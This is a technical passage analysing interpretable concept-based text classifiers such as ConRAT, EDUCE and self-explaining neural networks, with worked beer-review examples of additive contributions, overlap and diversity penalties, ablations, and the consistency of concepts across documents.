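Here $X$ is the sequence of word vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by its entry in the mask. A recurrent network processes $C_k$, and a LeakyReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, gives a vector $h'_k$. A linear projection turns this vector into one logit per class:

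$$P_k = W h'_k + b.$$

ConRAT applies the softmax to the weighted sum of the logits $P_k$, $\sum_k \alpha_k s_k P_k$. The presence score $s_k$ therefore appears twice, once in $C_k$ and once in the sum. Blanking out the words isn't enough to remove a concept, because the network still returns some output for a blank input and $b$ remains. Multiplying by $s_k$ in the sum removes both.

With two classes, positive and negative, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two totals. The log-odds of a positive prediction are therefore a plain sum:

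$$\log\frac{p_+}{p_-} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k, \qquad c_k = \alpha_k\,s_k\,(P_{k,+}-P_{k,-}).$$

The 12-word review from earlier, "Pours hazy gold with white head smells of lemon body feels thin", doesn't mention taste. In an invented model with slots for aroma, palate and taste, the generator fills the taste slot with "hazy gold with white", and the selector gives that snippet a 0.

| Concept | $s_k$ | $\alpha_k$ | Logits (neg., pos.) | Contribution (neg., pos.) | Effect on log-odds $c_k$ |
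|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 1 | 1.2 | −0.5, 1.0 | −0.60, 1.20 | +1.8 |
| Palate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9, −0.6 | 0.72, −0.48 | −1.2 |
| Taste | 0 | 1.5 | −0.1, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.12, 0.72 | +0.6 |

The probability of a positive rating is $\sigma(0.6)$, or 0.65. Removing the palate leaves +1.8 and raises the probability to 0.86, while removing the aroma leaves −1.2 and lowers it to 0.23. If the selector had included the taste snippet, the model would have counted a remark about colour as taste, adding 0.9 to the log-odds and raising the probability to 0.82.

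Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola cite this kind of removal as an advantage of additive models. Removing part of an image from an ordinary network's input requires replacing it with something, such as black pixels, and the replacement may itself affect the output. In an additive model, a concept's term can simply be set to zero. This makes it easy to compare stated contributions with changes in the output, which is a common test of faithfulness.

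Contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability. Removing the palate raised the probability by 0.21 in the example, but it would have raised it by only 0.03, from 0.95 to 0.98, if the log-odds had started at 3. A concept's contribution to a single class can also be misleading. A concept that adds 2.0 to the negative class and 2.3 to the positive class moves the log-odds by just 0.3.

### What is linear, and how to read the weights

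The model is linear in the concepts' contributions but not in the words. A recurrent network computes each $P_k$, so the effect of a word can depend on the other words in its snippet. For example, "thin" may lower the score in "body feels thin" and raise it in "not at all thin". The model gives no way to divide a snippet's contribution among its words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised a related objection, that the rationale model of Lei and colleagues shows which part of the input the network uses but not how the network uses it. ConRAT breaks the rationale into several parts, but the objection still applies to each of them.

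Antognini and Faltings write that $\alpha_k$ "can be interpreted as the degree to which a particular concept contributes". This is misleading if one reads the weight on its own. The weights are the same for all documents, so they can't show that the aroma mattered more in one review than in another. Their scale is also arbitrary. For any number $c$ other than zero,

$$\sum_k (c\,\alpha_k)\,s_k\left(\frac{W}{c}\,h'_k+\frac{b}{c}\right) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,s_k\,(W h'_k+b).$$

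Multiplying every weight $\alpha_k$ by ten and dividing $W$ and $b$ by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, would favour some scales over others, but the largest value Antognini and Faltings tried was $10^{-8}$. The equations also allow negative weights, which reverse the meaning of the logits.

Rescaling preserves the ratios between the weights, but these ratios don't reliably rank the slots by importance either. The predictor uses the same recurrent network, $W$ and $b$ for every slot, but it can learn to produce larger logits for some kinds of text. For example, a slot with weight 0.5 and logit differences of typically 4 moves the log-odds by 2, while a slot with weight 2 and differences of 0.5 moves them by only 1. The difference in $\alpha_k s_k P_k$ between classes measures a slot's contribution.

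Even the product includes a bias $b$ that doesn't depend on the words and enters once for each concept present. If it favours the positive class by 0.2 and all the weights are 1, a review with five concepts present gains 1.0 in log-odds, whatever words its snippets contain. The model could learn such a bias because reviews that cover more aspects may well get better ratings. A reader would see it only as a slightly more favourable contribution from every concept.

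### EDUCE's fixed contributions

With $z$ for the vector of presence scores, EDUCE's prediction is

$$p(y\,|\,x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\delta z),$$

where $\delta$ is a matrix with one weight for each pair of class and concept, and there is no bias. A present concept $k$ contributes $\delta_{y,k}$ to class $y$. With ten concepts and five classes, the output layer consists of 50 numbers, and the model can make at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different predictions. A reader can therefore learn from one table how every concept affects every class in any document, which is impossible with ConRAT.

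A concept's effect can't change sign, so an EDUCE concept for "aroma" could not distinguish a pleasant smell from a foul one, and the polarity has to be part of the concept. In Bouchacourt and Denoyer's ten-concept model for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset of sentences in five classes from very negative to very positive, four concepts are closer to "praise" or "criticism" than to topics. Concepts 3, 5 and 7 are often present in positive sentences and concept 8 in negative ones, and the weights in $\delta$ match this pattern. The dataset also labels the sentiment of individual words, but the researchers didn't use these labels in training. Apart from neutral words, the snippets for concepts 3, 5 and 7 consist mostly of positive words and those for concept 8 mostly of negative ones.

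EDUCE's beer concepts are more like topics, but some combine a topic with a judgement. Two of the ten mainly select text about the palate. One has snippets such as "creamy mouthfeel that", while the other has "mouthfeel is wonderful" and "carbonation is graceful". EDUCE would need about ten concepts to represent both good and bad remarks about five aspects, while ConRAT needs five.

Reducing a document to a few zeros and ones also lowers accuracy. On news articles in four categories, EDUCE reached 87.5%, compared with 92.1% for a recurrent network that used the full text. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the figures were 97.0% and 98.8%. The experiments don't separate the effect of the binary scores from that of using only short snippets.

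### Weights that depend on the input

The self-explaining neural networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow the weights themselves to vary from one input to the next:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, and a neural network computes the concept's coefficient $\theta_i(x)$ from the whole input. When there are several classes, each concept has one coefficient per class.

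Without a further condition, this form explains very little. For example, a network that computes $f(x)=x^2$ fits the form exactly, with one concept $h(x)=x$ and coefficient $\theta(x)=x$. At $x=3$ the coefficient is 3, which suggests that a small increase in the concept would raise the output by three times as much, but the true slope is 6. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that the unconstrained model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable.

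They therefore add a penalty that pushes the coefficients to act as slopes. If the coefficients were constant, $f$ would be linear in the concept vector $z=h(x)$, and its gradient with respect to $z$ would be $\theta$. That gradient is hard to enforce directly, but the chain rule connects it to the gradient with respect to the input:

$$\nabla_x f = \nabla_z f \cdot J_x^h,$$

where $J_x^h$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concepts with respect to the input. Putting $\theta(x)$ in place of $\nabla_z f$ gives a condition that the training program can calculate, and the penalty measures how far the model is from satisfying it:

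$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_x^h(x)\big\|.$$

The product rule shows what this penalises. Differentiating the sum gives $\nabla_x f = \sum_i \theta_i\nabla_x h_i + \sum_i h_i\nabla_x\theta_i$. The first part is exactly the term that the penalty subtracts, so

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i(x)\,\nabla_x\theta_i(x)\Big\|.$$

The penalty is large when the coefficients change quickly with the input. In the example of $x^2$, it equals 3 at $x=3$. It is zero when all coefficients are locally constant, but it can also be zero when changes cancel out. If two concepts both have the value 1, one coefficient can rise as fast as the other falls without adding to the penalty. The explanation would then shift from one concept to the other while the output hardly changed.

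Training minimises the sum of the classification loss, $\lambda\mathcal{L}_\theta$ and a term for learning the concepts. On handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report an accuracy of 99.1% with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post on a re-implementation by four students, reports a considerably larger loss of accuracy as the penalty grows. The students also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense. As with ConRAT's $\alpha_k$, the coefficient alone does not show a concept's contribution. The students note that a positive coefficient lowers the score if the concept's value is negative.

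The penalty also does not keep the concept values stable. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) made small changes to images of digits that moved the concept values towards those of another digit without changing the predicted digit. In one case, a 9 was still classified as a 9, although its concept values resembled those of a 2. The coefficients barely changed. Zheng and colleagues had similar success against a second model whose coefficients are constant.

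ConRAT's weights are constant too, so the finding may also apply to it. A small change of wording could make the generator select a different snippet or flip a presence score while every $\alpha_k$ stays the same. Antognini and Faltings don't report testing this. They also didn't adopt the gradient penalty, which would be awkward to apply to text. One can differentiate with respect to word vectors, but a small step from the vector for "thin" doesn't usually reach the vector for another word.

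The three models support different inferences:

| Model | Contribution to class $y$ | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | $\delta_{y,k}\,z_k$ | The effect of the concept in every document where it is present |
| ConRAT | $\alpha_k\,s_k\,P_{k,y}$ | The effect of this snippet, in this document |
| Self-explaining network | $\theta_{k,y}(x)\,h_k(x)$ | The effect in this input and, if the penalty worked, the effect of a slightly stronger or weaker concept |

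### What a plain sum cannot express

Suppose a thin body doesn't matter to a drinker when the taste is good, but lowers the log-odds of a positive rating by 2 when the taste is bad. Write $T$ for the contribution of taste and $B$ for that of the body. In a sum, the difference between a full and a thin body is always the same:

$$\underbrace{(T_{\text{good}}+B_{\text{full}})-(T_{\text{good}}+B_{\text{thin}})}_{\text{should be }0} \;=\; B_{\text{full}}-B_{\text{thin}} \;=\; \underbrace{(T_{\text{bad}}+B_{\text{full}})-(T_{\text{bad}}+B_{\text{thin}})}_{\text{should be }2}.$$

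No values satisfy both conditions. A self-explaining network can represent this preference because its coefficient for the body can depend on the taste. Its explanations would show a coefficient near zero in one review and a large one in another, but not the rule that connects them.

Better concepts alone don't solve the problem. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) gave a linear layer perfect information about which concepts an image contained. The layer's accuracy was only 0.77 on a task where the answer depended on an exclusive or (one object or the other, but not both), and 0.68 on a counting task. The paper's example of an illness that requires three of five symptoms is less convincing, since a sum can handle it. Each symptom adds 1, and a constant of −2.5 makes the total positive when at least three symptoms are present. EDUCE has no such constant, so it would need a concept present in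 every document to supply one.

One way around the limit is to learn a concept that already contains the combination. *Neural Concept Verifier* notes that a linear layer can solve the exclusive-or task if one concept is "orange square and no blue circle" and another is the reverse. In a beer review, a snippet such as "tasty though a bit thin" could combine two remarks in the same way if they are close together. ConRAT's generator could also capture an interaction, though less visibly. Because it processes the whole review, it could learn to select the remark about the thin body only when the taste is bad, and something harmless otherwise. The displayed explanation would still be a sum, but the generator would have handled the interaction before the addition.

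Statisticians know this limit from generalized additive models, which add up one nonlinear function per feature. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a function for each pair of features. In ConRAT's notation, the class scores would become

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k\,s_k\,P(x_k) \;+\; \sum_{j<k} s_j\,s_k\,Q(x_j,x_k),$$

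where $Q$ is a second network that scores two snippets together. Five concepts have 10 pairs and ten concepts have 45. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes a method that keeps the number down by fitting the single terms first and then adding the pair that most reduces the remaining error, one at a time. The explanation still becomes harder to read, as *BAM* (2026) observes of pairwise terms in general. A reader who wanted to know how much the taste mattered would find part of the answer in a term shared with the body.

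Neither ConRAT nor EDUCE includes such terms, and the results on beer reviews give little reason to add them. A recurrent network that used the full text and wasn't restricted to sums classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly. ConRAT, trained partly to imitate that network, reached 91.3% with ten-word snippets. But the task was only to predict whether the overall rating is good or bad, and ratings on a finer scale might depend more on how the aspects combine.

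## Penalties that keep concepts distinct

With only a prediction loss, all $K$ slots can settle on the same words. Suppose the closing verdict of a beer review, $x$, predicts the overall rating better than any other passage. Training then pushes every slot towards it, and if all of them select it, the sum of contributions becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,P(x) = \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\Big)P(x).$$

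This is a model with one snippet and rescaled logits. Other passages may add some information, so variety can lower the loss a little, but the gain is small when the verdict alone is enough to predict most cases.

Models with several attention heads, each computing its own weighted average of the word vectors, have a similar problem. Chen, Ling and Zhu (2018), in *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling*, trained a model with five heads to guess the age of Twitter users. In the one tweet they plot, which quotes Martin Luther King, three heads focus on "Martin" and the other two on "violent". Adding a penalty for similar heads made the five vary much more.

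Antognini and Faltings add two penalties to ConRAT's loss. The overlap penalty compares the positions of the snippets, and the diversity penalty compares their content.

### The overlap penalty

Let $M$ be the matrix whose $K$ rows are the masks. Entry $(i,j)$ of $MM^\top$ multiplies masks $i$ and $j$ word by word and adds up the results, so it counts the words that the two snippets share. Each diagonal entry compares a mask with itself and gives the snippet's length, normally $\ell$. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences from a matrix with $\ell$ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere:

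$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \big\|MM^\top-\ell I\big\|_F^2 = \sum_i (n_i-\ell)^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} o_{ij}^2,$$

where $n_i$ is the length of snippet $i$ and $o_{ij}$ is the number of words that snippets $i$ and $j$ share. Each overlap counts twice because the matrix is symmetric.

The 12-word review that begins "Pours hazy gold with white head" can illustrate this, with three slots and $\ell=4$. If the snippets start at words 1, 3 and 9, the first two share "gold with", and

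$$MM^\top-4I = \begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&4&0\\0&0&4\end{pmatrix}-4I = \begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives a penalty of $2^2+2^2=8$. Other starts give other values:

| Starts | Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9 | No shared words | 0 |
| 1, 3, 9 | Two snippets share two words | 8 |
| 1, 1, 9 | Two identical snippets | 32 |
| 2, 7, 10 | Two snippets share one word, and the last is one word short | 3 |

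The last row shows that the penalty also applies to snippets that the end of the text cuts off. A snippet that starts at the final word has length 1 and adds $(1-4)^2=9$, which is more than the penalty for two snippets that share two words. Without this term, a slot could avoid overlapping the others by shrinking to the last word or two of the review.

Differentiating the penalty gives the signal that reaches the generator:

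$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}}{\partial M_{k,t}} = 4\sum_j \big(MM^\top-\ell I\big)_{kj}\,M_{j,t}.$$

When the snippets start at words 1, 3 and 9, the derivative for slot 2 is 8 at each of the first four words, which belong to slot 1's snippet, and 0 elsewhere. The convolution described earlier sums these values within each chunk that slot 2 could select. The total is 32 for a start at word 1, 16 for the current start at word 3, and 0 for any start from word 5 onwards, so training moves slot 2 out of slot 1's snippet. Once the two snippets share no words, the derivative is 0 and the penalty doesn't push them further apart.

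This gradient handles cut-off snippets less well. For a slot that starts at word 11 and holds only "feels thin", the derivative is −8 at both words. The total is −16 for starts at 9, 10 and 11, since all three chunks include both words. The penalty is lowest for the full snippet at word 9, but the gradient estimate is no better for that start than for the current one.

Three four-word snippets can fit into 12 words without overlap in only one way: "Pours hazy gold with", "white head smells of" and "lemon body feels thin". The penalty is 0, although this arrangement separates "smells of" from "lemon". When $K\ell$ exceeds the length of the document, no arrangement reaches 0. Ten snippets of 20 words total 200 words, but the average beer review has 184, so 16 words must overlap with another snippet or extend past the end of the review. The lowest-penalty arrangement cuts three words off the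 last snippet and has each pair of neighbouring snippets share one or two words, for a penalty of 51. The snippets then cover the review at nearly regular intervals, whatever it discusses. Antognini and Faltings acknowledge that meaningful concepts are hard to extract in such cases, which is why they discard the most overlapping slots after training.

### From attention weights to chunks

The overlap penalty has the same form as an earlier penalty on attention. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-Attentive Sentence Embedding*, represented a text by up to 30 weighted averages of its word vectors. With one row of weights per average in a matrix $A$, and each row summing to 1, they penalised

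$$\big\|AA^\top-I\big\|_F^2.$$

An earlier attempt to push the rows apart by maximising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, proved unstable. Without any penalty, many rows put much of their weight on the same word. In one tweet, that word was "it", which reveals little about the author's age.

In this version the diagonal matters because the off-diagonal entry for two rows is small both when they focus on different words and when they spread their weight thinly over the same words. Two identical rows that spread their weight evenly over 12 words have an off-diagonal entry of 1/12, and the two off-diagonal entries add 0.014 to the penalty. The diagonal entries are also 1/12, far below their target of 1, and raise the total to 1.69. If each row instead puts all its weight on a different word, the penalty is 0. The diagonal therefore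 pushes every row to concentrate its weight, in the extreme case on a single word.

ConRAT's masks contain only zeros and ones, so a slot can't lower its measured overlap with another by spreading small weights over many words. Each off-diagonal entry is the number of words two snippets share. A full snippet has exactly $\ell$ words, so replacing $I$ with $\ell I$ makes its diagonal entry 0 from the start. The diagonal matters only when the end of the text cuts a snippet short. However, binary masks don't provide the exact gradient that soft weights do, so ConRAT relies on the straight-through estimate.

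### The diversity penalty

Snippets without common words can still have the same content. If a review praises the "smell of lemon" in its second sentence and the "citrus aroma" in its last, two slots could each hold one of these remarks with no overlap. The diversity penalty therefore compares the concept vectors $H_k$ that the selector computes from the snippets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(H_i,H_j).$$

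The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The penalty is the average over all pairs of slots.

Antognini and Faltings introduce this term because the overlap penalty doesn't stop the model from learning concepts of little relevance, and they say the term encourages fidelity as well as diversity. It is hard to see how it contributes to fidelity, since the formula doesn't contain the label. Snippets about the glass, the weather and the bottle's date would also have quite different vectors, so relevance has to come from the prediction loss.

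A translation experiment supports the use of separate penalties for words and content. In *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2018) applied a mean-cosine penalty to the outputs of eight attention heads and, in a separate run, a penalty to the positions the heads attend to. They scored the distinctness of both, with a maximum score of 1. The output penalty raised the score for outputs from 0.881 to 0.997 but barely changed the score for positions, which was 0.007 without a penalty and 0.006 with it. The position penalty raised the score for positions to 0.219 and barely changed the score for outputs. Using both penalties together did not improve the translations more than using the output penalty alone.

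The same experiment suggests a weakness in ConRAT's diversity penalty. The heads' outputs became more distinct while the heads attended to much the same words, so a network can lower a penalty on vectors by changing how it computes them. In ConRAT, only the selector uses $H_k$. It could lower the penalty by learning dissimilar vectors for two remarks about aroma, without changing either snippet. The predictor, which has its own recurrent network, would still add up two contributions from the aroma.

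### What the mean cosine allows

The lowest possible value of the diversity penalty follows from the length of a sum of vectors. Let $u_k = H_k/\|H_k\|$, so that every vector has length 1. Then

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\Big\|^2 = K + \sum_{i\neq j}\cos(H_i,H_j) = K + K(K-1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}},$$

and therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} \ge -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

The minimum is −0.25 for five concepts and −0.11 for ten. The penalty reaches it whenever the unit vectors add up to zero, even if some of them are identical. For example, with $K=4$, suppose slots 1 and 2 have the same vector $v$ and slots 3 and 4 have $-v$. Two of the six pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the mean is $-2/6=-1/3$, the minimum for four concepts. Four perpendicular vectors score worse, at 0, although they represent four different contents instead of two.

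*A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) uses the same sum to show that the largest cosine between any two vectors is also at least $-1/(K-1)$, and equals it only if all pairs have the same cosine. Such vectors form a regular simplex, so four of them point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Penalising the most similar pair would therefore rule out duplicates, which penalising the average doesn't.

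Li and colleagues report figures that suggest training approaches this minimum. They describe the penalised outputs as almost perpendicular, but the average in their formula includes each head's cosine with itself, which is always 1 and adds 1/8 to the average for eight heads. When these terms are excluded, the mean cosine between different heads is about 0 without the penalty and −0.14 with it, close to the minimum of −1/7. The heads' outputs were therefore already perpendicular on average, and the penalty pushed them towards cancelling out.

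ConRAT could reach such an arrangement only if its concept vectors can point in opposite directions. If the selector sets negative values to zero just before averaging, as many convolutional networks do, no cosine can be negative and duplicates always raise the penalty. Antognini and Faltings don't specify whether it does. Identical snippets would incur the overlap penalty either way. Duplicates could avoid both penalties only if they were similar remarks in different places, such as two compliments and two complaints.

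Squaring the cosines closes this loophole. *Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) uses a squared-cosine penalty on the weights of image classifiers because the penalty is lowest when the weight vectors are perpendicular. The vectors can all be perpendicular to each other only if there are at least as many dimensions as vectors. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) states that for $N$ unit vectors in $d\le N$ dimensions, the squared cosines, including each vector with itself, sum to at least $N^2/d$. This limit doesn't affect ConRAT, which has at most 20 concept vectors with roughly 100 dimensions.

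Squaring has a cost, however, because it treats opposite vectors as just as redundant as identical ones. A variant counts only positive cosines. *C2R* (2026) uses the squared positive part to detect redundant features in sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a language model's internal activity into a large number of features. The measures compare as follows for four vectors:

| Arrangement | Mean cosine | Mean squared cosine | Mean squared positive part |
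|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, opposite to each other | −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All perpendicular | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular simplex | −1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |

Only the mean cosine gives its best score to the duplicated pairs. The squared positive part does not penalize any arrangement without similar vectors, which seems closest to what distinct concepts require. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) squares all the products, including negative ones, again for sparse autoencoders.

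A different remedy gives similar pairs more weight by means of exponentials. Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, studied an objective of this kind to explain how classifiers arrange their classes. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) writes it as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(u_j\cdot u_i)}{\exp(u_i\cdot u_i)}.$$

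For four vectors, the duplicated pairs give 3.28 and the simplex gives 2.33. Lu and Steinerberger proved that the simplex is the global minimum whenever there are enough dimensions for it to exist.

### Presence scores and the combined loss

Both penalties ignore the presence scores, so that the model can't satisfy them by keeping a single concept. If the diversity penalty multiplied each cosine by $s_is_j$, keeping only one concept present would reduce every term to 0, however similar the snippets were.

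The effect on the overlap penalty would depend on how the scores entered the formula. Multiplying each mask by its score would put a 0 on the diagonal for every absent concept, adding $\ell^2$ to the penalty each time. Five separate snippets would then still have a lower penalty than one. Only a version that skipped absent concepts would let the model remove an overlap by dropping a concept without being penalized for its absence.

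Leaving out the scores also has a drawback, because the other slots then have to avoid even the snippet of an absent concept. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) handled this differently in *CAN*, which applies a similar penalty to attention in a model for restaurant reviews. They observed that the attention for unmentioned aspects often falls on words such as "to" and "the", so they averaged the weights of all unmentioned aspects into a single row, which let these aspects share such words without penalty. They could do this because their training data was labeled with the aspects each sentence mentions. ConRAT has no such labels, and its presence scores are still changing during training.

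The loss that ConRAT minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} + \lambda_D\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the cross-entropy between prediction and label. For models that also imitate a teacher network, Antognini and Faltings add $\lambda_T(\hat y_{\text{teacher}}-\hat y)^2$ with $\lambda_T=0.5$. They set $\lambda_O$ and $\lambda_D$ to 0.05 after a search of 16 random configurations, with seven possible values from 0.01 to 1 for each weight. They chose among the configurations by accuracy on validation data, not by the quality of the snippets.

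Equal weights don't give the two penalties equal force. For five ten-word snippets, the terms have these sizes:

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Two snippets share one word | +0.1 |
| Two snippets share three words | +0.9 |
| Two snippets become identical | +10 |
| Mean cosine rises from its minimum to 1 | +0.0625 |

For comparison, guessing at random between two classes has a cross-entropy of 0.69. As written, the overlap penalty nearly forbids overlaps of more than a few words, while the diversity penalty can influence the model only slightly. The paper doesn't mention rescaling either term, though the code might.

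### Training without the penalties

Antognini and Faltings also removed each penalty in turn, in the same five-concept setting as their test of the selector.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 89.64 | 47.60 | 19.23 | 26.90 |
| No overlap penalty | 91.05 | 31.50 | 13.16 | 18.37 |
| No diversity penalty | 90.85 | 34.49 | 11.69 | 16.95 |

F1 fell by about a third in both cases. Neither keeping the snippets apart nor keeping their vectors apart was enough on its own to match the snippets to the five aspects. The effect of the diversity penalty is surprisingly large for a term that can change the loss by at most 0.0625. Some of that effect could be due to chance, as with the selector.

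Even without the overlap penalty, the five slots did not all select the same text. If they had, the average precision over the aspects could hardly have exceeded 20%, because each annotated sentence belongs to one aspect, but it was 31.5%. The diversity penalty was still active in that model, and no published version omits both penalties.

Accuracy instead rose by 1.4 points without the overlap penalty and by 1.2 without the diversity penalty. With 5,000 test reviews, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the choice of test reviews alone probably doesn't explain the gains. Antognini and Faltings write that the increase is "certainly caused by spurious correlation with the ground-truth label". If so, the unpenalised slots pick up text that correlates with good ratings but isn't a reason for them.

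A simpler explanation is that a model minimising only the prediction loss can fit the training labels at least as well as one that must also satisfy penalties, provided that training finds the best solution in both cases. Under the penalties, one slot could still select the sentence that states the overall verdict while the other four select other text, which may be less predictive but still contributes to the prediction. The text that raises accuracy may also be good evidence, since the label is the overall rating and the verdict sentence is directly relevant to it. If several slots selected that sentence, accuracy could rise and agreement with the annotations for aroma or palate could fall without any spurious correlation.

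A model can also predict accurately without choosing poor snippets. Using both penalties, Antognini and Faltings trained a model with ten concepts, kept five after training, and reached an accuracy of 91.25% and an F1 of 27.97.

Similar penalties don't always reduce accuracy in other models. Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations*, tried both Lin and colleagues' penalty and a mean-cosine penalty in one classifier. Both lowered accuracy on all six of their datasets, by up to 2.6 points for the attention penalty and up to 14.2 for the mean cosine. Three of the papers predict star ratings from one to five for Yelp reviews, though with different models and test samples:

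| Source | Penalty | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | $\|AA^\top-I\|_F^2$ | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| Mehta and colleagues | $\|AA^\top-I\|_F^2$ | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Mean cosine of the heads' outputs | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Similar attention weights, up to a set distance | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Similar outputs, up to a set distance | 65.3 | 65.8 |

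On the restaurant reviews used by Hu and colleagues, adding the orthogonality term raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points in classifying remarks as positive, negative or neutral. All these models use soft attention, so their results are only a rough guide to how such penalties affect ConRAT, but they show that the penalties do not always lower accuracy.

Testing the models on reviews without the suspected correlations would help separate the two explanations. The test could use the less correlated subsets that Lei and colleagues constructed, or reviews in which someone has rewritten the relevant passage and reversed the label. On such data, the unpenalised models' advantage should shrink or reverse if it comes from spurious correlations, but remain if the penalties simply restrict the model.

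The 994 annotated reviews allow an easier check. Antognini and Faltings report the ablation only as an average over the five aspects, but the annotations could be used to see which sentences the unpenalised slots selected. If the slots mostly selected sentences about the overall impression, that would favour the simpler explanation, while mostly selecting text unrelated to the beer would favour Antognini and Faltings's explanation.

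## Keeping a concept's meaning the same across documents

ConRAT's overlap and diversity penalties keep the snippets within one document apart, but no term in its loss compares two documents. A model could divide every review into aroma, palate and taste and still put the aroma snippet in slot 1 of one review and slot 2 of the next. Antognini and Faltings write that the two penalties guide the model towards concepts that are both separable and consistent, but the formulas support only the claim about separability.

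To see why, swap the snippets of slots 1 and 2 in a single review and leave all other reviews alone. If $\Pi$ is the matrix that exchanges the first two rows, the new masks are $\Pi M$, and

$$\big\|(\Pi M)(\Pi M)^\top-\ell I\big\|_F^2=\big\|\Pi\,(MM^\top-\ell I)\,\Pi^\top\big\|_F^2=\big\|MM^\top-\ell I\big\|_F^2 .$$

The swap only rearranges the entries of the matrix, so the sum of their squares stays the same. The diversity penalty averages over all pairs of slots, so it doesn't change either if the selector computes concept vectors the same way for every slot, as the paper's description suggests.

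In the predictor, which all slots share, only the weight $\alpha_k$ depends on which slot a snippet is in. If both concepts are present before and after the swap, the summed logits change by

$$(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,\big(P(x_2)-P(x_1)\big).$$

In the invented model with weights of 1.2 for aroma and 0.8 for palate, the two snippets had logit differences of +1.5 and −1.5. Swapping them moves the log-odds from +0.6 to −0.6 and the probability of a positive rating from 0.65 to 0.35. With equal weights, the swap would not change the prediction.

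### What ties a ConRAT slot to its content

The weights $\alpha_k$ encourage some consistency during training. If remarks about aroma should count more than remarks about palate, the loss is lower when aroma always occupies the slot with the larger weight. But the shared network can learn to recognise remarks about aroma and give them larger logits. The weights could then all be equal, and the slots would be interchangeable.

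The generator provides a stronger tie because it computes separate scores for each slot. Suppose these scores come from a linear layer, the usual choice:

$$u_{k,t}=w_k\cdot h_t+b_k ,$$

where $h_t$ is the network's representation of word $t$. The vector $w_k$ is the same in every review, so slot $k$ always prefers the same kind of position. If $h_t$ encodes that a remark about smell starts at word $t$, a slot that responds to this will find such remarks in any review. The overlap penalty helps indirectly. Each slot samples its start without access to the other slots' samples, so a fixed division of labour is a simple way to avoid collisions.

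However, this division could follow position instead of meaning, because the representation can also encode where a word appears in the review. Beer reviewers often describe the look first and the smell next, as in the review with headings that Antognini and Faltings reproduce. A slot that learned to take the second sentence would then mostly contain remarks about smell. Some of ConRAT's coherence on beer reviews may therefore come from the order in which reviewers describe a beer. One could test this by shuffling the sentences of the test reviews and checking whether each slot still contains its usual content.

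### EDUCE's concept classifier

Bouchacourt and Denoyer make coherence part of the training loss. They add a linear classifier that receives one snippet, without the rest of the document, and has to identify the slot it came from. The slot number serves as the label, so no annotation is necessary. With $s_c(x)$ for the average word vector of the snippet in slot $c$, the classifier and its loss are

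$$p_\theta(c\,|\,s)=\frac{\exp(\theta_c\cdot s)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\theta_{c'}\cdot s)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}=-\sum_{c} z_c\,\log p_\theta\big(c\,|\,s_c(x)\big).$$

The presence score $z_c$ restricts the sum to concepts that are present. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}$ is the prediction loss.

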